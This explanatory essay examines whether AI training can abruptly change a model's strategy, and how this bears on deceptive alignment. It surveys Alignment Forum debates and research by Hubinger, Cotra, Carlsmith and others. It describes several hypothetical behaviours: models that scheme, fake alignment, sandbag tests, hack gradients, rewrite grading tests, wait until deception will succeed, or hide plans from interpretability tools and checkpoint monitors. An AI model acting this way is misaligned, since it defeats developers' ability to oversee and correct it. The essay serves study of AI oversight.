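# Gradual-change bias: can an AI system switch strategy abruptly during training?

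## What the gradual-change assumption says and where the name comes from

Gradual-change bias is the supposed tendency of neural-network training to change a network's behaviour only slightly at each step. Engineers train a modern AI system by making a huge number of small numerical corrections to it, and it is natural to suppose that small corrections produce small changes in behaviour. If so, a system that is good at cheating or at deceiving its developers must first have gone through a period of doing it badly.

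Developers test an AI system at intervals during training, and how much those tests can reassure them depends largely on whether the gradual-change assumption is true. If dangerous behaviour always starts out weak but visible and then grows, regular testing has a fair chance of catching it early, and the developers can stop the run and find out what went wrong. If a system can instead switch to quite different behaviour between two tests, a clean result is poor evidence of how it will behave even a day later.

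The name comes from a December 2021 forum post. Its author listed the tendency among the known features of neural networks but withdrew the claim after one reader objected.

### What happens in a training step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. It takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. The weights start out random, and training corrects them.

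At each training step, the software runs a small random sample of the data, called a batch, through the network and measures the errors with a formula called the loss. It then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase or decrease would reduce the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The software then moves all the weights at once, each a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers control how far the weights move by choosing a number called the learning rate. Researchers call this procedure stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where "stochastic" refers to the random sampling of batches.

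A spam filter with a single weight, *w*, can illustrate one training step. The filter multiplies one feature of an email, *x*, by *w* and flags the email if the result is above 0.5. The training target is 1 for spam and 0 for everything else. If *w* starts at 0.40, a spam email with *x* = 2 scores 0.40 × 2 = 0.8, which is 0.2 below the target. With squared error as the loss, the slope with respect to *w* is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 2 = −0.8, so raising *w* would reduce the error. At a learning rate of 0.05, the training step raises *w* by 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04, to 0.44, and the same email now scores 0.88.

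The filter flags an email whenever *x* is greater than 0.5 divided by *w*. This cut-off is its decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different answers. The step moved the boundary from *x* = 1.25 to about 1.14, so only emails between those two values switched from "not spam" to "spam". With half the learning rate, the weight would have moved half as far and fewer emails would have switched.

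So the gradual-change assumption holds in this small case. A large network goes through the same procedure, but with billions of weights, and its decision boundary is a crumpled surface in a very high-dimensional space, while the one-weight filter's boundary is a point on a line. Most of the dispute is about whether the large network also changes gradually.

Training repeats the step many thousands of times. The software periodically saves a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint, which engineers can load and test later. If it saves one every thousand steps, nobody examines the 999 networks between one checkpoint and the next.

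### The entry and its retraction

In late 2021 the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative piloted a programme to bring new people into alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger was its only mentor. Participants worked ten paid hours a week for six weeks, and at the end each wrote up and extended a piece of existing research from a list Hubinger had picked. He would then read the results and decide who went on to the next stage.

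*Evidence Sets*, one of these trial pieces, appeared on the Alignment Forum on 16 December 2021. Its author posts under a handle and introduces himself on the forum page *All of bayesian_kitten's Comments + Replies* only as Ameya, at the University of Tübingen. He labelled the post exploratory and estimated that the work behind it took 60 to 80 hours.

He planned to collect evidence from the machine-learning literature about what kinds of solution neural networks tend to learn. For each tendency, he estimated whether the effect was real and whether it would persist in much larger models. Anyone with a theory of how training would shape an advanced AI system could then check it against this evidence, and a theory that could not explain the evidence would be less credible.

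Most entries rested on published papers. Catastrophic forgetting, for example, the loss of old skills when a network trains on new data, was listed as definitely real and robust to scale, with high confidence. But the only reference for entry B1, "Gradual Change Bias", was a discussion with Hubinger. The author listed the size of the effect and how it changes with scale as unknown, and noted that he had added the entry because it seemed intuitive.

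B1 was the claim that a single SGD update does not dramatically change the decision boundary, and that nobody therefore needs to worry about an advanced AI system switching to a completely different kind of strategy after an update.

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about the scaling of neural networks, took this apart in the comments. He thought B1 was either obviously wrong or true only on definitions that have no bearing on safety, such as the average change in the outputs of a small network with conventional training. He saw no basis for even modest confidence that an update from a few examples could not change a very powerful network's behaviour in a way that mattered in the real world. He had four reasons:

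- Small causes often have large effects in physics and in the world at large, as when one snowflake starts an avalanche.
- Adversarial examples, which are inputs with alterations too faint for a person to notice, can completely change a network's answer, so an update that touches every weight might do the same.
- Choices are discrete, and where a system takes the higher-scoring of two nearly equal options, a minute shift in the scores can reverse what it does.
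- Engineers often build networks precisely so that they will change quickly, for instance in response to a few words of instruction or a handful of observations.

He added that the weights might not have to change. A shift in the network's activations, the temporary values it computes while running, could be enough. He also expected larger models to make the problem worse.

The author conceded B1 almost at once, writing that he was "certainly wrong" about it, but he did not accept every argument. Gwern had cited a theoretical result that ties vulnerability to adversarial examples to networks too small for their task, and the author replied that he had large networks in mind. He also thought that a network responding differently to different instructions was a separate and less interesting matter, since what the network has learned does not suddenly change. For discrete choices, he suggested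 that a better test was to look at the probabilities just before the decision. The worrying case would then be an update that raised a system's probability of choosing a catastrophic action from 0.9% to 51%. He thought it likely that this could happen.

bayesian_kitten also recalled that B1 came from a conversation with Hubinger about how to find the moment in training when a model starts to deceive. Hubinger suggested using transparency tools, which are methods for reading what goes on inside a network, to work out which strategy a model was following. If the model crossed a decision boundary and then came back, researchers could ask it why, in case the crossing was an early sign of deception. Watching the boundary in this way does not require crossings to be small, let alone require that a network be unable to change strategy in one update. bayesian_kitten said that he had over-generalised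 from the suggestion, and in the acknowledgements of *Evidence Sets* he claims all mistakes as his own, so it would be wrong to quote B1 as Hubinger's view.

In the same reply, the author kept part of the old intuition, writing that he thought the switch across the boundary would always be small, even in Hubinger's scenario. Gwern doubted that the tools would help in any case. If they could not find extremely sharp boundaries around particular inputs, he did not see how they could show what an arbitrary update does to the boundaries around all inputs.

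The author then moved B1 to a section headed "Mistakes", noting that it was probably not true and pointing to gwern's comment. He also added an entry on grokking, in which a small network that has memorised its training examples later learns, rather suddenly, to solve new ones. This led him to add "Sudden Shifts in Learning" to his summary list, suggesting that deep networks might change their decision-making strategy abruptly and perhaps unpredictably. He worried that it might be hard to forecast when a sudden shift will come, whereas the falling loss gives a fair idea of the direction and size of gradual change.

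The author marked the grokking evidence as low-confidence and important if true, and gwern called the grokking paper preliminary. When the author later cited sudden gains in large language models as further examples, gwern was not convinced that these were grokking, and he warned against lumping different phenomena together too early. The exchange shows that B1 had very little support when it was added to the list. But it contains no measurement of how much a real update changes a large model, and it could not settle whether B1 was false.

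### Two meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" in the name is misleading, because the post used it in a technical sense unrelated to prejudice or error.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias*, which the post links to, takes its definition from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*. An inductive bias is whatever assumption must be added to the data for a learner's conclusions to follow logically. For example, a program that sees one white swan and predicts that the next will be white has gone beyond its data, but the prediction follows if we also assume that all swans are the same colour. Without some such assumption, a learner could not learn from any amount of evidence. It learns faster if the assumption fits the world, and otherwise learns slowly or learns the wrong thing. Yudkowsky contrasts this with statistical bias, which is a systematic direction in errors and never good in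 itself.

For neural networks, a bias in this sense is whatever makes a training method favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. Many settings of the weights will reproduce the same training examples, but training reliably reaches some kinds and not others. B1 belonged to a catalogue of such preferences. In that setting, "gradual-change bias" names a possible fact about training, like "networks tend to find simple solutions", and listing it is not an error.

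B1 still fits slightly awkwardly in the catalogue, because most inductive biases concern where training ends up, while B1 concerns how fast behaviour changes along the way. The two are connected, since a process that can move only in small steps will tend to stop at solutions that small steps can reach, but the author did not say this explicitly.

Critics of the claim understand the phrase differently. For someone who agrees with gwern, gradual-change bias is the mistaken habit of assuming that small steps in training must mean small steps in behaviour. This is bias in the psychologist's sense, and the author's edit somewhat encourages that reading, because the entry is now under the heading "Mistakes". Someone who says that gradual-change bias is real may therefore mean either that networks do change gradually or that people wrongly believe they do.

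### Five claims under one name

People who argue about gradual change often have different quantities in mind. At least five separate claims go about under the name:

1. A training step changes the weights only slightly.
2. A training step changes the network's output probabilities only slightly.
3. A training step changes the network's capability, what it can do when it tries, only slightly.
4. A training step changes the network's strategy, the general way in which it goes about getting a result, only slightly.
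5. Each generation of models is only slightly more capable than the one before.

Of these claims, the one about weights is the closest to plain fact, because engineers choose the learning rate and can make the weights move as little as they like, though this slows training. It also matters least for safety, because a change in weights does no harm by itself.

When gradual change is defined by output probabilities, much depends on what counts as a slight change and which inputs are included. Researchers often use KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and average it over many inputs, but an average can hide a large change on a few of them. Suppose that after an update a model responds exactly as before to 9,999 prompts out of 10,000, while on the remaining one its probability of giving a harmful answer rises from 1% to 99%. Averaged over all the prompts,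 that probability has risen by about one hundredth of a percentage point. The update is very gradual by this measure, even though the model is now almost certain to give a harmful answer to one of the prompts. Gwern's complaint about definitions that are irrelevant to safety is about this kind of average.

A model's strategy can change while its capability stays the same. For example, a coding model might learn early in training how to edit files, including the file with the tests that grade its work. For a long time it leaves that file alone and solves the problems honestly, but later in training it begins to rewrite the tests. It could have done so all along, so only its strategy has changed. An examiner who tracks its scores on a coding benchmark might see nothing unusual, or might see an improvement. A model's capability can also change while its strategy stays the same, as when it gets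 steadily better at solving problems honestly. Evidence that capabilities grow smoothly is therefore not by itself evidence that strategies change smoothly.

The claim about generations doesn't describe change during training. Successive models are usually separate networks, and they may differ in size, data and design. Each could train smoothly and the finished models could still be very different from one another. Finished models could also improve steadily from one release to the next even if every one of them changed abruptly during training, so a chart of that progress doesn't show what happened within any single run.

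B1 conflated some of these. Its premise was about the decision boundary, which concerns outputs, but its conclusion was about strategy. The conclusion follows only if a new strategy always causes a large change in outputs on the inputs that somebody is watching. The entry gave no argument for that, and a model with a new aim may, for a time, answer nearly every question as it did before.

### One step or many

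The distinction between a one-step change and a rapid transition applies to the whole list. A one-step change is a large change in behaviour between two consecutive training steps. A rapid transition takes many steps but still fills only a small part of the training run.

Suppose that during a training run of 100,000 steps, a model goes from never cheating on a certain kind of task to always cheating on it, and the change takes 500 steps, or 0.5% of the run. If the change is spread evenly, the cheating rate rises gradually, by 0.2 percentage points per step. But engineers who save a checkpoint every 1,000 steps could easily find that the model never cheats at one checkpoint and always cheats at the next. They could not tell from their records whether the change was gradual or happened in a single step.

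As originally written, B1 ruled out only a change that happens in one update. It described what happens "after an update", so it is consistent with a rapid transition spread over several updates. The author replaced it with evidence from grokking, in which networks shift from one strategy to another "in a short time", but not necessarily in one update. Taken strictly, then, grokking does not refute B1. It does undercut the reassurance that people drew from B1, which depended on the whole change being slow enough for somebody to notice it and act.

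How slow that is depends on the people checking as much as on the network. In the example above, a test every 50 steps would have caught the cheating at around a tenth of its final rate or less, if the test had enough questions and looked for the right thing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the matter as an open research problem. It has asked researchers whether developers can monitor the variables that determine the phases of training, efficiently and at scale, so that they have a chance to intervene early. It also asks whether interventions at a few critical moments would be enough, or whether training needs continuous control throughout.

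## Safety arguments that depend on gradual change

Researchers who rely on gradual change are usually worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model has goals its developers did not intend but behaves well in training so that they will not change it. Such a model would do well on ordinary behavioural tests for the same reason. Some researchers hope that gradual change would let developers detect the problem before the model can deceive them competently. Others think that training could not produce such a model in small steps.

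### Oversight throughout training

Hubinger worked out a plan for catching such a model in 2019, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. An overseer inspects the model during training and penalises it if there seems to be a real chance that it will behave unacceptably once in use. An honest mistake counts as acceptable, but deceiving the developers does not. The overseer can be a person working with the help of the model itself, which raises an obvious problem, because a model that has already gone wrong is a poor judge of itself. One way round this is to let an older copy, which the developers already trust, do the judging. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

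1. The developers have an early copy of the model that they can trust.
2. With human help, that copy can recognise unacceptable behaviour in a later copy, provided that the later copy is not yet able to deceive it.
3. The model cannot become able to deceive the overseer in the interval between two checks. *(This premise needs gradual change.)*
4. When the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, the developers can go back to a copy from before it began and retrain from there without it.
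5. Therefore no unacceptable model gets past a check, and the copy that passes can be the trusted copy for the next round.

Suppose the model would need more than 1,000 training steps to learn to deceive the overseer. The developers save a copy of the model after every step, and the overseer tests the newest copy after 1,000 steps. If it behaves unacceptably, the overseer can use binary search on the saved copies to find a step where the behavior became unacceptable in about ten tests. The developers then retrain from the copy saved just before that step.

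Hubinger adds in a footnote that what matters is how many steps pass before the model can fool the overseer into approving it, not how many pass before it can become unacceptable. So the plan could still work if a model turned against its developers in a single step, because the overseer would catch it if it was bad at hiding the change. Only the model's ability to deceive this particular overseer has to grow slowly. This is a weaker assumption than entry B1 in *Evidence Sets*, which denied that the strategy itself could change in one update.

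In *Gradient hacking*, also from 2019, Hubinger argues that a single check at the end of training would not be enough. A deceptive model might know that developers will look for deceptive thinking only once, just before release. It could then try to steer its own training towards a successor that does the same harmful things out of fixed habit, with no deceptive thinking left to find. For example, the model could check whether its goal still meets some condition and perform terribly if the goal does not. Training works out the effect of changing each weight while holding the others fixed, so any change to the goal would appear to worsen performance, and training would leave the goal alone. This scenario is hypothetical, and Hubinger does not test it with an experiment. He proposes inspecting the model throughout training, which takes more work than a single check, so that developers catch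 the deception as soon as it starts.

The inspection tools then have to use few enough resources to run constantly. Hubinger suggests that this may be feasible if developers train very large models on huge batches, because training then takes fewer steps. He is interested in tools that compare a model before and after each update. But fewer steps also make premise 3 harder to believe. If a run reaches the same final model in a tenth of the steps, each step has to account for about ten times as much of the total change on average, which leaves more room for a dangerous change between two checks.

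Matthew Barnett, writing on the same forum, doubted that such tools would catch a deceptive model. A tool gives the overseer a simplified description of the model, and a model that understood the tool could hide its plans in whatever the description leaves out. Hubinger agreed that there was little hope once a model was already trying to fool the tools. He wanted to use them earlier, to steer training away from such models. For instance, a model that cares only about its current task has no reason to deceive anyone for a later benefit. It would first have to start caring about the longer term, and the developers could watch for that change. Barnett still thought that detecting deception in a finished model was less hopeless than Hubinger suggested, but he accepted that monitoring models during training would probably help a great deal.

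Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised Barnett's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agreed with Hubinger and made the condition explicit. Preventing deception can be much easier than detecting it in an arbitrary model if training adds it slowly, so that the model does not suddenly become perfectly deceptive. The whole plan depends on this condition, and neither Shah nor Hubinger offered evidence for it in the exchange.

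Hubinger also states the condition more precisely. He divides possible models into a safe region, where models pass some precursor test such as caring only about the present task, and a danger zone, where they are deceptive. He wants a buffer between the two, made up of models that fail the precursor test but are still harmless. Training must start outside the danger zone and never cross from the safe region into it in a single step, and every step inside the buffer must lead away from the danger zone. If the overseer checks only every hundredth step, the crossing must take at least a hundred steps. He points out that this limits how much the model can change for a given change in its weights, so the condition could be very hard to meet if small changes in the weights can cause large jumps in the model.

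He counts clumsy, detectable deception as part of the danger zone. Early in training, the overseer may spot every deceptive turn because the model is bad at hiding it, and the developers might conclude that they will always get a warning. Once the model is more generally competent, it could hide the next turn well from the start. Penalising the deception that the overseer finds is also risky, because a model can avoid the penalty by hiding its deception better instead of stopping.

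### The incompetent manipulator

Someone commenting on an essay by Ajeya Cotra was more hopeful about clumsy deception, and argued that it could stop training from ever reaching the competent kind. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Cotra imagines a model called Alex, which learns from human feedback on a wide range of tasks. She argues that Alex would come to "play the training game", doing whatever earns the highest reward, including manipulating the people who score it. In the *Appendices* to the essay, she says that if developers keep scaling up this kind of training, she expects an AI takeover eventually, even if they test for unintended behaviour and change the training to eliminate it. The commenter's argument against this was:

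1. Gradient descent follows a nearly continuous path from a random network to the final one, and moves only towards higher reward.
2. Every capability that a test can measure is a continuous function of the weights. *(This premise, capability continuity, needs gradual change.)*
3. Manipulating supervisors is a capability of this kind.
4. So before training can reach a competent manipulator, it must pass through an incompetent one, which fools careless supervisors but not careful ones.
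5. With traps, heavy penalties and unannounced checks by careful supervisors, developers can make an incompetent manipulator earn less reward than a random network.
6. Therefore training will not go through the incompetent manipulator, and will never reach the competent one.

Capability continuity is about the weights of one network, whereas Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity is about how capabilities rise with compute, research effort and data. The commenter thought capability continuity was not exactly true, but approximately true of almost every task so far, and admitted that virtually nobody was making the effort that premise 5 calls for.

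Premise 5 makes the wrong comparison. A random network can do nothing useful, so a model able to manipulate anyone will already earn far more reward than a random network through honest work. The argument needs a stronger premise, that at every point in training, a model earns less reward by manipulating a little than by not manipulating at all. This could be false if supervisors are careless on even one kind of task.

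Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, defends a similar hope in *continuity assumptions*. He contrasts a true step, where a quantity jumps from one value to another, with a steep but continuous cliff that only looks like a step from far away. If the change is continuous, there are systems in between, including some that try to deceive and are bad at it. In his example, developers constantly test a model for deception during training, using a set of "tripwire" tasks. Assuming continuity, he says, the model will not go from being really bad at deception to killing everyone in one training step. The developers would see the scores rising more steeply and could slow down or stop.

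This only works if they measure the right thing, though, and a reader replied to Kulveit that people sometimes find out only afterwards which variable they should have watched. Another commenter raised a mathematical objection to capability continuity, which is that a continuous function can still be too steep for its continuity to be reassuring. Suppose a model's success rate at fooling a supervisor depends on a single weight *w* through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−10,000(*w* − 0.5))). This function is continuous, but the success rate is 0.7% at *w* = 0.4995 and 99.3% at *w* = 0.5005, so a training step of just 0.001 takes the model from almost always failing to almost always succeeding. Every success rate in between corresponds to some value of *w*, so the incompetent manipulator does exist mathematically, but training skips over it, and nobody ever gets to run that network or penalise it.

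The argument needs a limit on the slope, which mathematicians call Lipschitz continuity. Some training methods restrict how far a model's outputs move in one update, as measured by KL divergence, but that is not the same as limiting the change in every capability. The commenter who raised the problem thought large slopes were especially likely in models with memory, because such models do much of their learning outside gradient descent. The original author replied that a large gain in capability from a single step would still be very surprising, and asked for empirical evidence, but would not bet the future on the assumption that change is gradual.

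### A planner that waits

Another commenter on Cotra's essay accepted that capabilities grow smoothly and described how deception could still appear all at once. In this scenario, Alex develops a general ability to plan for reward and a rough understanding of itself and its surroundings. It then gets steadily better at understanding and persuading people, because these skills are useful for harmless work such as clearing up a user's misunderstanding of science. From time to time Alex considers deceiving its supervisors, correctly judges that it is not good enough to get away with it, and doesn't try. Eventually it becomes good enough and deceives them.

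A made-up example shows how sharp the switch can be. Suppose that deception earns Alex 1 more unit of reward than honest work if it succeeds, and 9 fewer if someone catches it. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain from deception is *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9, or 10*p* − 9. This is positive only when *p* is above 0.9. Now suppose that training raises *p* by 0.0001 per step. At *p* = 0.89995, the expected gain is −0.0005 and Alex is honest. One step later, *p* is 0.90005, the expected gain is +0.0005, and Alex deceives its supervisors whenever it gets the chance.

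In that one step, the capability grew by a hundredth of a percentage point and the strategy reversed. Alex's first attempt has a 90% chance of success. For a long time, Alex would have been an incompetent manipulator if it had tried, but it did not try, so the penalties in premise 5 were never applied. Heavier penalties only delay the switch. If the penalty for getting caught is 99 instead of 9, Alex waits until it has a 99% chance of success, and the developers are even less likely to notice the first attempt.

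The example assumes that Alex is trying to maximise reward, which the commenter was unsure about. It also assumes that Alex knows its chance of success. If Alex believes the chance is 90% when it is really 60%, four in ten of its first attempts will fail, and the developers will get their warning after all.

Randomness in Alex's choices could also expose its deception. Suppose it deceives with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)), where *g* is the expected gain. When *p* is 0.5, *g* is −4 and Alex deceives about 1.8% of the time. In 10,000 opportunities it would make about 180 attempts, and the supervisors would catch about 90. But if its choices are four times as sensitive to the expected gain, the probability falls to about one in nine million. The developers therefore get less warning if the model follows its calculation more strictly.

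The commenter who proposed the scenario also suggested catching Alex by looking for the plans it rejects. If a planner considers deception and decides against it only because it would fail, developers might be able to find that in its written reasoning, or with interpretability tools, and step in well before the switch. This seems the best reply to the planner scenario, but it works only if developers can see the model's reasoning and that reasoning reflects how the model actually decides. Penalising every mention of deception may also just teach the model to leave it out of its written reasoning.

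Developers could also measure *p* directly by telling a copy of the model to deceive supervisors in a controlled test. This takes advantage of the smooth growth in capability that the scenario allows. However, a model could hide its skill by failing the test on purpose.

### Can small steps lead to scheming?

Gradual change might protect developers even if nobody monitors training. If training can take only small steps, and each step has to improve performance immediately, it may be unable to produce some kinds of model.

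David Wheaton uses this idea to argue that deceptive alignment has less than a 1% chance of emerging by default in transformative AI. He names four ingredients: goals about the outside world, goals that extend beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what the developers want, and awareness of being a model in training. Much depends on the order in which they arrive. His argument is, in outline:

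1. A model has no reason to fake good behaviour unless it has long-term goals and also knows that it is in training.
2. Training changes a model by small steps, each in the direction that most improves performance on the current batch. *(This premise needs gradual change.)*
3. Slightly longer-term goals bring no benefit from faking to a model that is unaware of training, and slightly more awareness brings none to a model that cares only about the present.
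4. Even in an aware model, faking does not pay until its goals reach past the end of training. Goals that reach only part of the way compete with the current task and cost reward.
5. Meanwhile, a language model learns from ordinary text what it means to follow instructions and respect ethical norms, so small steps in later training can point it at what the developers want.
6. Therefore the model will very probably adopt the intended goal before it has any reason to fake it.

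A toy formula helps show why Wheaton needs premise 4 as well as premise 3. Let *a* be the model's awareness of training and *h* the reach of its goals into the future, and suppose that faking improves performance by *a* × *h*. The slope with respect to *a* is *h*, and the slope with respect to *h* is *a*. When *a* and *h* are both zero, so are the slopes, and training raises neither. But if the model gains some awareness for unrelated reasons, the slope with respect to *h* becomes positive, and training starts to extend the model's goals further into the future. Under premise 4, this doesn't happen, because faking has no benefit until *h* is very large.

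The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a much higher estimate in *Scheming AIs* (2023). By "scheming" he means doing well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for the model itself or other AI systems. He estimates about a 25% chance that a model will scheme if it is somewhat better than human level, pursues goals coherently and understands its situation, and if developers train it by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks.

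Carlsmith thinks it matters a great deal where the long-term goal comes from. The goal might arise for an unrelated reason and happen to motivate scheming, or training might create it because a scheming model would earn more reward. Training's small steps are a serious obstacle in the second case but much less of one in the first.

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith discusses Hubinger's example of a model that wants gold coins within the current episode and comes to want them over all time. This change is simple to describe, since it only removes a time limit. But training would need to reach it through a sequence of tiny changes that each improve reward, and it isn't clear that such a sequence exists. If the model's time horizon grows a little but it still can't expect to escape modification within that time, it gains nothing from scheming.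 Carlsmith compares this to a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family in the near future. It seems that no tiny adjustment to his synapses would make him devoted to the distant future.

Even so, he does not rule it out. People once had a similar intuition that eyes could not evolve through small useful steps, and they were wrong. A large network can change in an enormous number of directions, and intuition is a poor guide to where it can end up. Carlsmith also describes an easier route, in which one drive among many, such as a long-term curiosity, starts to motivate a little scheming. Once the machinery for this exists and works, training can give it more of the network's resources, with each small increase raising the reward. Small steps could therefore enlarge a part of the model that already schemes, even if they cannot turn an honest model into a schemer from scratch.

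He is also less confident than Wheaton that the ingredients will arrive in a safe order. A model that has learned from a lot of text may already be close to understanding its own situation, which leaves little time to correct its goals first. Developers may also be encouraging long-term goals without quite meaning to. Training a model to refuse to help make a bomb, even one that would not go off for decades, arguably teaches it to care about the distant future.

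Arguments about order also assume that the path training takes affects the final model. Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes high path dependence, where different training runs can converge on very different models depending on the path they take, from low path dependence, where the path matters much less. Wheaton's argument is strongest when path dependence is high. If training favours one kind of model strongly enough, it may eventually produce that kind whichever ingredient comes first, and Carlsmith accepts that his own analysis of the path would then be irrelevant.

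### Changes of strategy without a training step

A model can also change its strategy while its weights stay the same. The best-known example is the "treacherous turn", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system cooperates while it is weak, and cooperates better as it gets smarter, but turns on its developers without warning once it is strong enough. In Bostrom's story, the developers test the system in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and let it out because the results are so good.

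The planner from the earlier example could do this with no further training. Suppose it has an 85% chance of getting away with deception under close supervision. Its expected gain from deceiving is 10 × 0.85 − 9 = −0.5, so it behaves honestly. If the developers then move the same network to a job where people check its work less often, and its chance rises to 95%, the expected gain becomes +0.5 and it begins to deceive. No number of inspections during training would have revealed this change, because it happened afterwards.

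A model might also change its behavior only when it sees a particular trigger. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger discusses an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano involving RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Nobody has published its factors, and finding them is extremely hard, but anyone who has them can check them with one multiplication. A deceptive model could behave well until the factors appear in its input. The developers cannot produce that input for a test, but someone may well publish the factors while the model is in use. A simpler trigger is the date, from which the model may be able to infer that training is over.

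Triggers undermine the statistical reassurance that clean tests ordinarily provide. Hubinger first considers a model that behaves unacceptably at random, with the same unknown probability in training and in use. If every probability is equally likely at the outset, and the model behaves acceptably *m* times in training, the chance of at least one failure in *n* later uses is *n*/(*m* + *n* + 1). After a million clean trials, the chance of a failure in the next thousand uses is about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't apply to a model with a trigger, because the cases in training are not a fair sample of the cases in use.

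A model can also learn while it is running. *Evidence Sets* sets this aside, but it may matter just as much for safety. Hubinger points out that a model could run its own learning process, and that a guarantee about the outer training process might not extend to whatever strategy the inner one arrives at. The "sharp left turn", a scenario in which capabilities suddenly generalise far beyond training, raises a similar worry about gains that do not come from gradient descent. Christiano answers that a model still aligned at that point would try to keep its new ways of thinking aligned, although he accepts that it could fail.

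Hubinger's hardest case here is a model that is not deceptive now but would become deceptive if it had more time to think or more information about its situation. The overseer would find no hidden plan, because the model has not made one yet. To rule out this change, the overseer would have to predict what the model would conclude in every situation it might face once deployed.

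## What mathematics guarantees about a single training step

Calculus gives a good estimate of how far an output moves when the weights change by a small enough amount. Let *f* be any smooth output of the network, such as its score for one answer to one prompt, and let Δ*w* be the list of changes to the weights. The first-order formula is

Δ*f* ≈ ∇*f* · Δ*w*

Here ∇*f* is the list of slopes of *f*, one for each weight. The dot means we multiply each slope by the change in the same weight and add the results. In plain gradient descent, Δ*w* is −η∇*L*, where η is the learning rate and *L* is the loss on the batch, so the formula becomes Δ*f* ≈ −η ∇*f* · ∇*L*. An output therefore changes a lot if its slopes are steep and line up with the slopes of the loss.

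In the spam filter from earlier, training on an email with *x* = 2 raised the weight by 0.04. An email's score is *w* × *x*, so its slope with respect to *w* is *x*. The score of an email with *x* = 1 that was not in the batch therefore rises by 1 × 0.04 = 0.04. The formula is exact here because the score is a straight-line function of the weight.

In a large network, an output can change substantially even if each weight moves only slightly. If an output has a slope of 0.001 with respect to each of a billion weights, and each weight moves by one millionth in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.000001 = 1. Small weight changes are therefore weak evidence, by themselves, that the network's outputs have changed little.

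Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland derived a formula, restated in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), for how training a language model on one prompt changes the log-probability of an answer to another. The change is approximately the learning rate times three factors: the error on the training example, the overlap between the network's slopes at the two prompts, and a conversion from scores to log-probabilities. The approximation error shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts it to about a quarter. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) explains that in very wide networks with small learning rates, the overlap stays almost fixed throughout training. For real language models, Ren and Sutherland found only that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable.

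Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, tested the first-order estimate on two models, Qwen3-1.7B and Pythia-2.8B. At several checkpoints they copied the model, applied one gradient update to the copy, and measured how much closer it came to the answers that the fully trained model would later give. The squared correlation between the estimated and measured changes was about 1, which is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning steps stay within the range where the estimate holds. But they measured an average over many answers, so a large change on one rare prompt would barely have affected the result.

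### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the network's slopes stay constant throughout the step. The steep curve from the previous section, 1/(1 + e^(−10,000(*w* − 0.5))), is an extreme case where they do not. At *w* = 0.4995 its slope is about 66, so the formula predicts a rise of 6.6 percentage points for a step of 0.001. The curve actually rises from 0.7% to 99.3%.

A Lipschitz limit guarantees that if the slope never exceeds *K*, the output cannot change by more than *K* times the length of the step. The steepest slope of this curve is 2,500, so the limit for a step of 0.001 is 2.5, or 250 percentage points. This rules out nothing, because the output cannot change by more than 100 percentage points anyway.

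Slope limits for deep networks tend to be useless for a similar reason. Each layer can amplify a disturbance from the layer before, so the worst-case limit multiplies the amplifications of all the layers. If each of 80 layers could at most double a disturbance, the guaranteed limit would be 2^80, or about a trillion trillion, times the original. Real networks usually amplify disturbances far less, but researchers have to measure this because the mathematics does not guarantee it.

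Some networks are not continuous. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token (a word or word fragment) to a few of many sub-networks, and a tiny change in the router's scores can swap one sub-network for another. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, note that rounding differences between two pieces of software can be enough to change the router's choice. In their example, a token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001. The incompetent-manipulator argument assumes that capability changes continuously, which is strictly false for such models, although nothing suggests that swapping a sub-network usually changes a whole strategy.

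### Limits on updates in reinforcement learning

Another approach is to directly limit how much the outputs change. Engineers have a practical reason to do this in reinforcement learning, where a model acts and training makes its well-rewarded actions more likely. They use data from the old model to estimate which changes would improve the reward, and those estimates become unreliable if the new model behaves very differently. They call the set of models close enough to the old one for the estimates to be reliable a trust region.

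They usually measure closeness with KL divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q*, this is the sum, over all outcomes, of *P* × ln(*P*/*Q*), measured in nats. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and swapping *P* and *Q* generally changes its value.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that a similar method never lowers the expected reward if its penalty on divergence is large enough. The proof used the largest divergence across all situations the system could face. The required penalty made the steps very small, and a separate limit for every situation was impractical, so they limited the average divergence instead, to 0.01 nats in all their experiments. The average limit worked well on simulated robots and Atari games, but they could compare it with the stricter limit only on a simple pole-balancing task.

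Two years later, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced a simpler method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It became the standard method for language models. PPO calculates the ratio of the new probability to the old one for each action in the data. Once that ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2 in the direction that training favours, moving it further earns no more credit. This rule, called clipping, removes the incentive for a large change but does not forbid one. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that clipping is neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee.

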